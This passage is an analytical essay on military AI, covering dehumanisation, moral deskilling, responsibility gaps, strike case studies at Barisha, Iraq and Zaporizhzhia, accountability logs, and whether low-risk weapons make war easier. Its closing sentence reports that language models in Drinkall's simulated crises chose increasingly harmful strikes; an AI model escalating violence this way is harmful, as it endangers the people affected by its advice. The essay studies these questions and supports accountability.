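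Renic and Schwarz find these conditions in very different conflicts. In the Boer War, British forces swept the countryside as if they were hunting and counted a weekly "bag" of people killed, wounded or captured. The Nazi camps classified prisoners with coloured triangles on their uniforms. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and troops came to regard anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a possible enemy. Wayne Smith, a US medic there, said the body count gave soldiers an incentive to kill.

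The American drone programme is their most recent example. It first targeted confirmed senior terrorists, but the standard for choosing targets slipped as the strikes became routine. An intelligence source said that analysts stopped using a target's name and called the person a "selector". Barack Obama, who ordered many of the strikes as president, later said that the programme "starts giving you the illusion that it is not war".

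Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to worsen all three of Kelman's conditions. The machine's apparent expertise replaces a superior's authority. Programmers, commanders and operators each do part of the work, and none of them decides to kill a particular person. The target becomes a pattern in the data that matches an enemy's closely enough.

They say that this isn't morally close to genocide. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, is less careful, and writes that killing by autonomous weapons is no different from the mass murders of the Nazi bureaucracy. The comparison ignores the purpose of the killing. The Nazis set out to murder people who threatened no one, whereas a weapon that complied with the law would attack only fighters and military objects, and limit the harm to everyone else.

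People did the killing in all of these historical cases, and few refused, though most could have. Human presence did not stop those massacres, so it may not be much of a safeguard now. Renic and Schwarz also acknowledge, in a note, that many drone crews have described their work as intimate and distressing, and that the dehumanisation was mainly a matter of policy. Watching people through a camera for days can make them more real to the crew, even from thousands of miles away.

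Organisation can also protect people, through routines such as a rule that two independent sources must confirm each target or a checklist that includes looking for children. Renic and Schwarz accept this, and object only when calculation, classification and efficiency become the main concern. They do not say exactly when that happens.

A weapon can follow its instructions perfectly and still kill the wrong people if its makers define "fighter" too broadly, as the training data for Lavender reportedly did by including police and civil defence workers. Soldiers given such a definition might also kill many innocent people, but one of them might notice that a man who fit it was a farmer and tell the others. An autonomous weapon would keep killing farmers until someone outside the system discovered the mistake. Whether a machine obeys the law better than soldiers therefore depends on how well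 people write its definitions and whether they find out when they were wrong.

### A skill that nobody practises

In the 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, foresaw that people might want to hand hard moral decisions to machines. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, recalls that Wiener counted this among the technology's main dangers. One reason to agree is that people may get worse at decisions they no longer make.

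The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. She worries that soldiers could lose moral skills just as factory workers lost craft skills when machines took over their work. Judging when to hold fire depends partly on practice. If machines make these judgements, young soldiers may never learn to make them, and there will be fewer experienced soldiers to teach them.

Güneysu applies the idea to autonomous weapons and expects the loss to be gradual. Soldiers would mostly check and maintain the machines, and military virtues would survive largely in name. But the evidence is thin. One of Güneysu's two case studies concerns "signature strikes", in which the US used drones to attack groups of men because their behaviour resembled that of terrorists, often without knowing who they were. Those strikes had terrible results, but a pilot made the final decision and several other people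 usually watched the video. They show that people can judge badly even with plenty of practice, which isn't what Vallor is worried about.

Armies lose skills they neglect, as the US military's shortage of targeting specialists shows. Targeting is a technical skill, and nobody has measured whether moral skills fade the same way.

It is doubtful that war teaches moral restraint. In the US Army's 2006 survey in Iraq, troops who had seen heavy combat were more likely to have mistreated civilians. Killing also harms some of the people who do it. Claude Eatherly, an American pilot with a fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima, suffered intense guilt and became a psychiatric patient. Renic and Schwarz cite Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, who argue in favour of autonomous weapons that they could spare soldiers this kind of injury. The belief that killing ought to weigh on somebody's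 conscience is a strange reason to make a 20-year-old do it.

Armies could also preserve the skill through training, as airline pilots practise landings that the autopilot usually handles. Soldiers could work through difficult cases in simulators and explain their decisions to experienced officers. Heller notes that no exercise can reproduce a realistic fear of death, so such training wouldn't fully prepare soldiers. It might be enough for headquarters staff, who rarely face that fear.

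Those who write the rules for the machines and those who take over when the machines fail would need the skill most. An officer who has never had to decide whether to shoot a child with a radio may not think to write a rule for that situation.

### When a person still presses the button

Shany and Shereshevsky think their argument mostly doesn't apply to decision-support software. An officer who follows the software probably does so because it seems better at identifying lawful targets. The officer can still decide separately whether to spare a lawful target. They consider the formal ability to refuse sufficient, even under heavy pressure, and point out that we hold soldiers criminally responsible for what they do under such pressure.

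Merely allowing people to refuse is too low a standard. Orwell spared a man because he saw him. An Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender's list would have learned little about the person except that he was a man. Schwarz and Renic quote a description of work with targeting systems like Maven in which someone approves as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. People working at that speed may refuse, but they see almost nothing that could make them want to, so being allowed to refuse would hardly ever save anyone.

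Heyns's argument applies to decision-support systems only when human approval is a formality. He accepts weapons under "meaningful human control", meaning that people make the real decisions and can answer for them. Someone who reads the file and thinks about the strike meets that standard, but someone approving 80 targets an hour probably doesn't.

Renic and Schwarz's warning applies fully to decision support, since people were making the decisions in Vietnam and in the drone programme. Vallor's warning also applies, though an army has more control over whether it comes true. Officers will get regular practice in making judgments if they form their own view before they see the software's recommendation, but none if they only approve it.

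Heller would keep people in the loop when the machine can't be trusted and remove them when it can. That makes sense if their only job is to catch errors. If they are also there to spare people whom the law would let them kill, they have a job even when the machine is always right. To do that job, they need to see the person they are about to kill and be able to refuse without proving that the software was wrong.

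## Who answers for a wrongful death when software helped choose the target?

If an officer was free to refuse a strike, the victim's family can fairly ask why the officer approved it. The officer may struggle to give a good answer if software proposed the target and there was less than a minute to look at it. Philosophers worry about a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine's behaviour came between human decisions and the outcome.

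Answering for a death can mean several things, which depend on different facts.

| | What it depends on | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | A person did wrong, and had enough knowledge and control to act differently | Blame, and perhaps remorse |
| Criminal guilt | A person committed a crime with the state of mind that the law requires | Trial and punishment |
| State liability | People acting for a state broke its international obligations | The state stops and makes reparation |
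| Duty to investigate, admit and compensate | A credible report says that a force killed civilians | An inquiry, an honest account and help for the family |

An army's duty to investigate a wrongful death, admit it and compensate the family does not depend on finding someone to blame. The army can tell the family what happened and pay for a funeral even if everyone involved behaved well.

### Machines that nobody fully controls

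*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people answer only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. For ordinary machines, the operating instructions determine who had control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

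Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, along with how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to steer. It drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there, the programmer's method was sound, and the vehicle relied on information it had gathered on Mars. Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over a growing class of such machine actions to take responsibility for them.

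His vehicle goes on learning after delivery. An army can avoid that by training a model, testing it and then leaving it unchanged. The army would still not know everything the model had learned, because a neural network contains no readable list of its rules. Testers can only give it examples and look at the results.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but each of the people behind the aircraft has a defence.

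If the programmer warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. The programmer also can't predict what a learning system will do later. Sparrow compares blaming the programmer with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. This defence fails if the programmer was negligent, for example by skipping tests.

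The operator may have had no way of knowing that the software was wrong. Sparrow describes fighter pilots whose displays use AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether a pilot is responsible for shooting down an aircraft wrongly marked as an enemy. An officer with 20 seconds to review a name is in a similar position, and usually did not choose the time limit. Matthias considers having an expert check every result, but objects that nobody would need the machine if there were enough experts. This objection overlooks software that finds leads for people to check, but it does apply to an army that buys targeting software because it has too few analysts.

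The commander is the most obvious person to hold responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks the commander would be punished for a decision they didn't make. The machine can't be punished instead, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

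Sparrow concludes that an army using such weapons must either hold no one responsible for some deaths or punish officers unfairly. He thinks this rules out the weapons, because respect for an enemy requires that someone can answer for killing him, and because the dead person's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

He objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, and he wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery.

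### What a commander can know in advance

Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem. Commanders already answer for risks they take with people and equipment they don't fully control.

Suppose tests show that 5 per cent of a system's recommendations are wrong, and a commander approves 1,000 strikes without any other check. The commander can't know which strikes will hit the wrong target, but can expect about 50 to do so. An investigator who considers each death separately may put it down to bad luck, but the 50 mistaken strikes together are the expected result of a policy the commander chose. Whether the commander deserves blame depends on the alternatives. Choosing the software would be defensible if the old method would have led to 100 mistakes, but not if an extra hour of checking would have prevented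 40 of the 50.

This reply works only if someone has honestly measured the error rate and told the commander what it is. According to Lawfare, more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, so a commander who relied on a detection alone could hardly have claimed surprise at a mistake. If a ministry hides the error rate or never measures it, its officials deserve much of the blame instead.

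A small gap in responsibility remains, because a well-tested system used within its limits may still fail in a way that nobody had reason to expect. A well-made bomb can fail like this too, if its tail fin breaks in flight. Such a death is a tragedy for which nobody is to blame, but armies and the law already deal with accidents of this kind.

Another proposal is for an officer to agree publicly, before anyone uses the weapon, to answer for whatever it does. The victim's family would then know whom to confront. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make the officer guilty, and more senior people could easily use the officer as a scapegoat.

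*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) denies that responsibility is the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that such weapons are wrong in principle. If a weapon spared many civilians, a rare death with nobody to blame would be a weak reason to ban it, though the victim's family would still need an explanation.

In practice, responsibility is more often hard to trace than absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that tracing it becomes harder as people and machines share tasks in more complex systems. A wrongful strike may involve an analyst who left a record out of date, a developer who set a threshold, a general who demanded more targets and a captain who approved this one in a minute. Each can blame the others, but all four had some control, so this is not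 Matthias's gap. Large organisations had the same problem long before AI.

### Crimes and honest mistakes

AI weakens criminal responsibility more than other kinds. The central war crime here is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. An officer who attacked a lorry because he believed the software had correctly labelled it a missile launcher did not intend to attack civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. Even if it is, the officer can argue that it was reasonable to trust a system the army had tested and issued.

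Under the rule of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish those crimes. The rule generally requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software can't commit one. It could apply to a commander whose staff knowingly put civilians on a target list, but not to one whose staff honestly trusted a bad list, though that commander could still be guilty of giving an unlawful order.

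Prosecutors had this difficulty before AI, since people who attack a hospital by mistake don't intend to kill patients either. But software can make such mistakes more common, and also easier to excuse because everyone in the chain can say they relied on it.

States have fewer grounds for avoiding responsibility. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) argues that AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility. A commander must authorise a weapon's use in line with humanitarian law, and the state answers for that commander. If an army fielded weapons that could rewrite their own rules, Pacholska would treat the weapons' conduct much like that of a state organ, such as the army.

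She finds the real weaknesses in older law. It is unclear how far an honest mistake excuses an attack on civilians. A mechanical malfunction usually excuses the state because it counts as force majeure, an event beyond the state's control, but a design fault that the state overlooked may not. Governments therefore have a reason to describe an AI error as a malfunction, though that would often be misleading. If software labels a lorry a launcher because the two look alike in its training data, it is working as built, so the mistake is closer to a design fault.

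State liability can also be hard to enforce. International courts can usually hear a case against a state only if that state has agreed to their jurisdiction. Bereaved families often have no court to go to, which leaves many of them dependent on the army's willingness to investigate itself.

### The van near Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Barakat Ahmad Barakat was passing in a van with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. He says they had finished work at an olive press and were driving him home through the village of Barisha. American aircraft attacked the van, killing both friends and blowing off Barakat's right hand.

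Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book about Project Maven, reports that the software correctly detected a van that people had missed. People decided that the van was hostile, and the ground commander called in the attack.

The American broadcaster NPR sued to obtain the military's confidential 2020 review of the strike. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) uses the review to reconstruct the timing. Troops saw the van turn onto the road towards the hideout and did nothing to ward it off as it travelled 165 metres. At 15 miles per hour, that would have taken about 25 seconds. An aircraft then fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, which at that speed gave the driver two or three seconds to stop. The aircraft hit the van, and US forces fired at the men again as they fled.

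The reviewers concluded that the men had shown hostility by ignoring the warning. They also recorded that a pilot had seen secondary explosions, which suggested weapons in the van, but they could not establish what had exploded. They apparently never contacted Barakat. A military analyst recommended a secret annex with any evidence that the men were fighters, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it.

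Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon legal adviser, told NPR that the review focused on whether the troops had acted reasonably and did not properly assess whether they had killed civilians by mistake. Soldiers on a dangerous night raid may have had good reason to fear an approaching van even if the men in it were farm workers. Acting reasonably is a defence against blame, but the military used it to avoid admitting a mistake.

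In NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024), Central Command said a second review was nearly finished and would make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. Shabibi reports that the military never released the results. By 2024 Barakat had waited five years. He could not find work because of his injuries, and said his family had not eaten meat for a year.

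The military knows who commanded the troops at Barisha, who called in the attack and who fired, so the case is not an example of a responsibility gap. Maven may have made the strike possible by revealing the van, but without Maven the troops might have met the van at closer range, with less time to think. It is not publicly known whether the commander knew that software had found the van.

### A letter of condolence in Iraq

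The military's response to the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was better in one respect, because it admitted killing him. The 20-year-old student was standing a few metres from a parked car when a US strike hit the car on the night of 2 February 2024.

The military told Airwars that it could not tell whether this was one of the strikes Maven had supported, so AI's role is unknown. The public also does not know who approved the attack on the car or whom they meant to hit.

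Whether anyone is to blame depends on the missing facts. If software misidentified an ordinary car as a militia vehicle and nobody checked, the officers who approved the attack may deserve blame. If the car belonged to a militia commander and planners had no reason to expect a passer-by, the strike may have been lawful and nobody may have done wrong.

According to Airwars, most sources said al-Rawi belonged to no militant group, though one listed him among a militia's "martyrs". The military accepted that he was a civilian. In January 2025 the head of the US Air Force signed a letter of condolence to his elder brother. The letter did not describe the strike or explain whether anyone would face consequences. His family say they received no money from the United States, and Central Command would not comment. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered them about £141 towards repairing their house.

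The family therefore received an admission and sympathy, but no explanation or compensation, though neither required finding someone guilty. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. An army could pay for accidental deaths in the same way, though a family could receive payment and still not know what happened.

### The drones over Zaporizhzhia

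The strike closest to Sparrow's imagined case happened in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using an autonomous system.

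Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, describes how Ukrainian experts believe the drones work. An operator programs a drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and onboard software picks the final target as the drone approaches. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the software had learned to recognise propane tanks. This drone failed to get around a nearby building and blew up before reaching them.

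The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, though it comes from one side in the war. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and the group of about six that included this one sent no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, which cost a few hundred dollars. One was unencrypted, and they said it held pictures of the terrain and code specifying which kinds of object to attack. Reporters saw two other drones from the attack, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

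Software made the final choice of target, so this was an autonomous weapon as the term is used here, but several people still have a great deal to answer for. Between them, they chose a petrol station in a city, trained the software to look for propane tanks, which explode, and sent an experimental weapon there in waves. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, so unless this one was serving the Russian army's enemies in some important way, the decision to target it was unlawful, and people made that decision before the launch. Even if it was a lawful target, the attackers could expect people to be there buying fuel.

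The artillery comparison is more apt because the drone failed to get around a building and fell short, as a shell might. It did not decide to kill three people against its operators' wishes. It seems hard to blame Nvidia, which said it does not sell these computers in Russia and can't trace each one through resellers.

The press reports from August mention no charges and no Russian inquiry. Ukraine can investigate the wreckage but can't question the people who launched the drone. It couldn't question a crew that had steered the drone by hand either. Someone is still responsible despite the drone's autonomy, but the war prevents anyone from holding them to account.

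### Could logs make responsibility easier to trace?

AI might also make responsibility easier to trace than it is in ordinary combat, because computers can record events in far more detail than frightened soldiers remember. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia drones is right, investigators could read what kinds of targets the makers had chosen. They could not have learned as much from the remains of an artillery shell, and a captured gunner might have lied.

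For this to work, an army would need to save more than the final recommendation. A useful log would contain:

- the images and other data that the software received
- the exact version of the software, its settings and who chose them
- its recommendation, and how certain it was
- what the officer saw, which other evidence the officer opened and how long the review took
- the orders, time limits and civilian-harm threshold then in force, and who set them

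The record of orders and time limits protects junior staff. Without it, a log might show only that a captain approved a strike after 45 seconds, and the captain could take the blame for a general's decision to allow only 45 seconds. Sparrow worried about this kind of unfairness to officers.

With the saved data and software, investigators could rerun the recommendation, changing one detail at a time, such as the lorry's outline or position, to see what had produced the wrong label. They could not test a soldier's memory this way. The test would not fully explain what a neural network had learned. A log cannot show what an officer was thinking, but it would show whether the officer had opened any evidence that contradicted the software.

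A log helps a family only if someone outside the chain of command can read it. At Barisha, recorded times and aerial images cast doubt on the claim that the men had ignored a warning. NPR sued to get these records and obtained a censored copy three years after the strike. The public did not learn of Maven's role until 2026.

The military had meanwhile demanded better records from its critics than it would share. Its reviewers discounted photographs of the burnt van because they lacked metadata, the hidden record of when and where someone took a picture. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* points out that Facebook and WhatsApp remove metadata automatically, and that none of the US military's 93 earlier requests to Airwars for information mentioned it. US forces had filmed the area from the air, so they were much better placed than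 villagers to determine when and where the strike happened.

Armies can reasonably object to publishing logs, which could reveal informants or the limits of their sensors. But an investigator with a security clearance who did not report to the command that carried out the strike could read the full log in secret. The family could receive a shorter account of what the software identified, whether anyone checked it and what went wrong. Al-Rawi's family could have had such an account without learning anything about how Maven works.

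The army would also have to keep the log for years, since the military was still reviewing the Barisha strike almost five years later. An autonomous weapon may destroy its own log when it explodes, or leave it in the enemy's hands, so the unit that launches it could keep a copy of the instructions it loaded, with the name of the officer who approved them. That copy would show who had sent a drone to look for propane tanks at a petrol station, though it would not record the last seconds of the flight.

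## Do precise, low-risk weapons make war easier to start?

The weapons available to a government may influence its decision to go to war, and even a perfect log of how people died in that war would not record this influence. If AI halves the number of civilians who die in each war, but governments fight three times as many wars, more civilians die in total. The same arithmetic applies to strikes, except that nobody can count the wars a government would have avoided if its weapons had been worse.

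### Killing without being at risk

The law lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers, which would be murder in peacetime. Seth Lazar's *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* summarises Walzer's explanation that people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten the lives of others. Soldiers on each side threaten those on the other, so all of them may kill.

The law professor Paul Kahn (2002), in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*, argued that American military policy was pushing against the limits of the idea that soldiers may kill because they endanger each other. Suppose a drone pilot in Nevada kills a man carrying a rifle in Yemen. The man can't hurt the pilot, so by this reasoning the pilot seems to have no right to kill him. An army ought to protect its own soldiers, but the better it protects them, the weaker its justification for killing becomes.

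Paul Kahn concluded that when only one side is at risk, war must become policing, with different rules and institutions to control the use of force. As the philosopher Robert Simpson explains in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry* (2015), an army may bomb a camp full of enemy soldiers who are not attacking anyone, but police may use force only against people they reasonably suspect of wrongdoing, and may kill only to stop an imminent threat to someone's life. Under police rules, the pilot could shoot the man in Yemen if he was about to kill somebody, but not because he belonged to an armed group.

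The usual reply is that soldiers' right to kill never depended on shared danger. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* describes a villain who attacks you without any excuse. When you fight back to save your life, you endanger him, but he doesn't gain a right to kill you, because he is in the wrong. Danger isn't necessary for a right to kill either. A police sniper who shoots a gunman to save his hostages is in no danger, and nobody thinks the sniper should first step into the open. A drone pilot may likewise kill fighters on their way to massacre a village, because the pilot is defending the villagers.

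This answers the paradox, but it takes away a permission that soldiers have long relied on. If the right to kill comes from a just cause, a pilot who fights for an unjust one has no moral right to kill anybody, however much danger the pilot is in. Even with a just cause, the killing has to protect someone. Simpson argues that killing an enemy stops being justifiable if he is so badly armed that he hardly threatens the stronger side's soldiers. That seems right if he threatens nobody else either, but an enemy who can't hurt a drone pilot may still be able to kill many villagers.

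Simpson also doubts that policing would save lives. If an armed group camps near a border and prepares to attack, an army can bomb the camp. Police would have to wait for the attack or go in and arrest the fighters, who would probably resist. The stronger side was supposed to act like police because it was safe, but policing would end that safety, and more people might die on both sides. Simpson thinks this could change if technology made soldiers almost invulnerable at close quarters. Robots that could capture people might have the same effect, and an army that owned them would find it harder to justify killing people it could have arrested.

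Low-risk weapons can also be safer for civilians than the alternatives. Carnegie Council's *Willing to Kill But Not to Die?* describes how American aircraft bombed Yugoslavia from 15,000 feet or higher to avoid losses, arguably at greater risk to people on the ground. A drone can fly lower without endangering its pilot, so its operators have less reason to put civilians at risk to protect themselves.

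### Did humane rules make war endless?

Samuel Moyn, a law professor at Yale, worries less about the pilot's right to kill than about how long the pilot's country keeps fighting. The Quincy Institute's summary of his 2021 book, *Humane*, asks whether efforts to ban torture and limit civilian deaths have only strengthened the military enterprise. Moyn takes the idea partly from Leo Tolstoy, who opposed the founders of the Red Cross. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *Humane*, Tolstoy believed that humane rules let wars break out more often or continue endlessly.

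Moyn applies this to the American wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Campaigners and government lawyers argued about how the United States treated prisoners and whom its drones killed. As the fighting became more humane, the public saw fewer shocking images and had less reason to object, and less attention went to whether the country should be fighting at all. Moyn writes that the focus on humane treatment "contributed significantly to a perverse outcome". He wants fewer wars, not crueller ones, and he fears a future in which a few powerful states control other peoples with hardly any killing.

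The introduction to Tocqueville 21's *Humane* (2021), a forum on Moyn's book, reports that all the reviewers considered the book a vital contribution. John Witt, a legal historian who teaches with Moyn, challenges its history in Just Security's *Oh, the Humanity*. He accepts that lawyers applying proportionality to individual targeting decisions is new, but points out that rulers have been limiting war for their own benefit for centuries. Seventeenth-century armies forbade their soldiers to plunder villages partly because a soldier who was robbing peasants wasn't fighting the enemy. In 1856 the European powers banned privateering, the use of private ships to raid enemy trade, which weaker naval powers such as the United States relied on.

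Witt's examples show that Moyn exaggerates how new humane war is, but they don't refute his main claim. If anything, they support the idea that limits on cruelty can make war more useful to strong states. Witt's complaint that Moyn neglects technology is more relevant to AI. If drones and guided missiles made clean war possible, and the law changed only afterward, then AI could make war cleaner still and more tempting even if humanitarian lawyers did nothing to promote it.

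Just Security's *Polemical Pacifism* objects that Moyn asserts that humane rules prolong wars without comparing them with other causes. It argues that wars against terrorist groups are hard to end because nobody knows what victory would look like, governments refuse to negotiate, and opponents can call any withdrawal a defeat. It also notes that leaving Afghanistan was broadly popular with Americans. Humane rules evidently hadn't made them willing to stay, though the war took 20 years to end.

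Recent events don't fit Moyn's account very well either. Strikes on Somalia began to rise after the US government loosened its rules, and the Trump administration complained about "stupid rules of engagement" soon after it attacked Iran. Neither campaign seems to have needed a reputation for being humane. Crueller wars wouldn't necessarily be shorter, though. Frederick the Great thought "short and lively" wars were the humane kind, but the war in Gaza was harsh without being short.

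Moyn may still be right about the Obama years, when officials defended drone strikes as careful and lawful. To test his claim beyond those years, historians would have to compare wars with similar aims and enemies but different levels of restraint, and see whether the more restrained ones lasted longer.

### A lower price for going to war

The threshold argument rests on political incentives rather than humanitarian law. Voters dislike seeing their own soldiers die, so a government that expects heavy losses has a reason to keep negotiating. If drones and missiles do the fighting, that reason weakens. If the strikes also kill few civilians, allies and foreign publics have less to object to. The government may then attack in a dispute it would otherwise have settled or put up with.

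The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL published an early version of this argument, in which leaders might even use casualty-free attacks to win support at home. Terry and McQuinn observe that powerful states use remote technology partly to reduce domestic opposition, which suggests that governments expect it to have this effect.

War with these weapons may also be less safe than it seems for the country using them. Simpson writes that large gaps in technology push the weaker side towards terrorism against civilians. People who can't reach the soldiers attacking them may attack an embassy or a train instead. A government that counts only its own military losses will therefore underestimate the harm the war could do to its people.

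The philosopher Jai Galliott, whose work Simpson describes, argues that the enormous technological advantage that makes war less risky for a strong state also makes it harder to justify. A just war has to be a last resort, and a country with such an advantage can usually deal with a weaker opponent in some way short of full-scale war.

Defenders of low-risk weapons reply that governments sometimes fail to fight when they should. Simpson cites Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu, who argue that states will be readier to stop atrocities abroad if drones reduce the danger to their own troops. The threshold argument also seems to count against body armour and field hospitals, since they too save soldiers' lives. Yet few people think an army should withhold them to discourage its government from fighting.

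The disagreement is therefore about which additional wars governments would fight. Suppose that in a generation a government would fight one justified war and one unjustified war with riskier weapons, but three justified wars and five unjustified ones with low-risk weapons. If each unjustified war kills 10,000 people, the four additional ones kill 40,000. If each of the two additional justified wars saves 50,000 lives overall, the low-risk weapons save a net 60,000 lives. If each saves only 10,000, the result is a net loss of 20,000 lives.

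Nobody has real figures to replace these, but the 2011 intervention in Libya is a reason for some caution about the optimistic ones. NATO's military victory over the Gaddafi government was never in doubt, but the country later collapsed politically, and slave markets appeared on its coast. Cheap weapons let governments begin a rescue at little risk to themselves, but don't make them stay and help rebuild, which may cost far more than the bombing.

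### What the public accepts

If the threshold argument is right, public opinion ought to restrain governments less when their weapons are safer or more precise. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey on military AI of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

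Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three, such as finding safe evacuation routes, didn't directly involve killing. The others were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. People in every country rated the non-lethal uses highest and the fully autonomous system lowest. Even so, the system's average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

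Jungherr and colleagues then examined which attitudes went with support for all six uses taken together.

| Attitude, measured on a 7-point scale | Change in support for each additional point |
|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 |
| AI is dangerous for society | +0.10 |
| International rules and cooperation work | +0.10 |
| Major powers behave responsibly | −0.02 |
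| Machines should never decide to kill | −0.01, too small to distinguish from zero |

Moral opposition to killing by machines made a clear difference only when the researchers looked at lethal uses separately, and the difference was largest for the fully autonomous system. Public opinion may therefore make governments hesitate to remove people from the decision to kill, but it does little to stop them from using decision-support systems like Maven.

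Oddly, people who considered AI dangerous were more willing to let armies use it. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may expect rival states to build military AI and want their own country to have it too. They may also see AI as powerful enough to do both good and harm. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The Ipsos poll also can't show that AI makes people more willing to go to war. People who accept military force also accept military AI, but they may have held their views on force before they heard of military AI. The questions were about how a country fights, not whether it should go to war. Ipsos asked them in January 2026, a month before the attack on Iran and the deaths at the school in Minab, so the answers may be different now.

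Witt mentions American surveys that bear more directly on the threshold, showing that the public strongly prefers huge numbers of enemy civilian deaths to the deaths of American troops. If so, keeping soldiers safe probably does much more to make a war acceptable at home than protecting foreign civilians does. That would favour the threshold argument over Moyn's, and an army could make its strikes more precise without making war much more popular.

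An experiment could test this by describing the same crisis to several thousand people and asking whether their country should attack or keep negotiating. The researchers would randomly vary how many of the country's soldiers and how many foreign civilians would probably die, and whether AI would choose the targets. They should also vary the reason for attacking. If safer weapons increased support for stopping a massacre but not for seizing an oilfield, the result would favor Beauchamp and Savulescu's side of the argument.

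### Asking AI whether to fight

A government can also consult AI about whether to go to war. One traditional condition of a just war is a reasonable prospect of success, since it is wrong to cause so much suffering for nothing. AI might seem well suited to judging this because it can calculate probabilities. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, takes that possibility seriously because people have judged their prospects so badly. Leaders have gone to war out of revenge, fear and frustration, and have regularly expected to win sooner than they did. Experts also underestimate a country's chances, as in February 2022, when many in Russia and the West thought that Ukraine would quickly collapse.

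Renic doubts that AI would have done better. Software can compare tanks, money and population, but it can't easily measure morale, determination or luck. What counts as success also differs from war to war. For Ukraine it could mean surviving as an independent state, recovering the land lost since 2022, or also retaking Crimea. A model might reasonably give Ukraine a high probability of surviving and a low one of retaking Crimea, but the government would still have to decide which of these goals was worth dying for.

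Renic's deeper worry is that leaders will stop asking such questions once they have a number. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics, many of them inaccurate or irrelevant, and paid too little attention to the country's history and what its people wanted. In Libya, AI would surely have predicted a quick victory correctly, but victory was the wrong thing to focus on. Leaders could also lose their political judgement if they rarely used it, much as Vallor fears soldiers could lose moral skill.

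These examples show that the danger is real, but not that AI makes it worse. The officials in Vietnam reduced a war to numbers without it. With a present-day language model, a president could have asked what might happen to Libya after Gaddafi fell, and might have gotten a more sobering answer than from advisers who wanted the war. Renic mostly describes leaders failing to ask such questions, and it isn't clear whether AI would make them ask less or more.

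Limited strikes are a better reason to worry, since governments order them more often and with less debate. A single raid can set off a larger war, and Renic thinks AI could encourage "action bias", the tendency to act when doing nothing would be wiser. Goalkeepers facing a penalty, for example, usually dive even though they could stand still. A minister shown a list of five possible strikes may likewise order one when it would be wiser to wait. Leaders also cannot count on AI to calm them down just because it lacks anger. In Drinkall's simulated crises, language models chose more harmful strikes as time went on.

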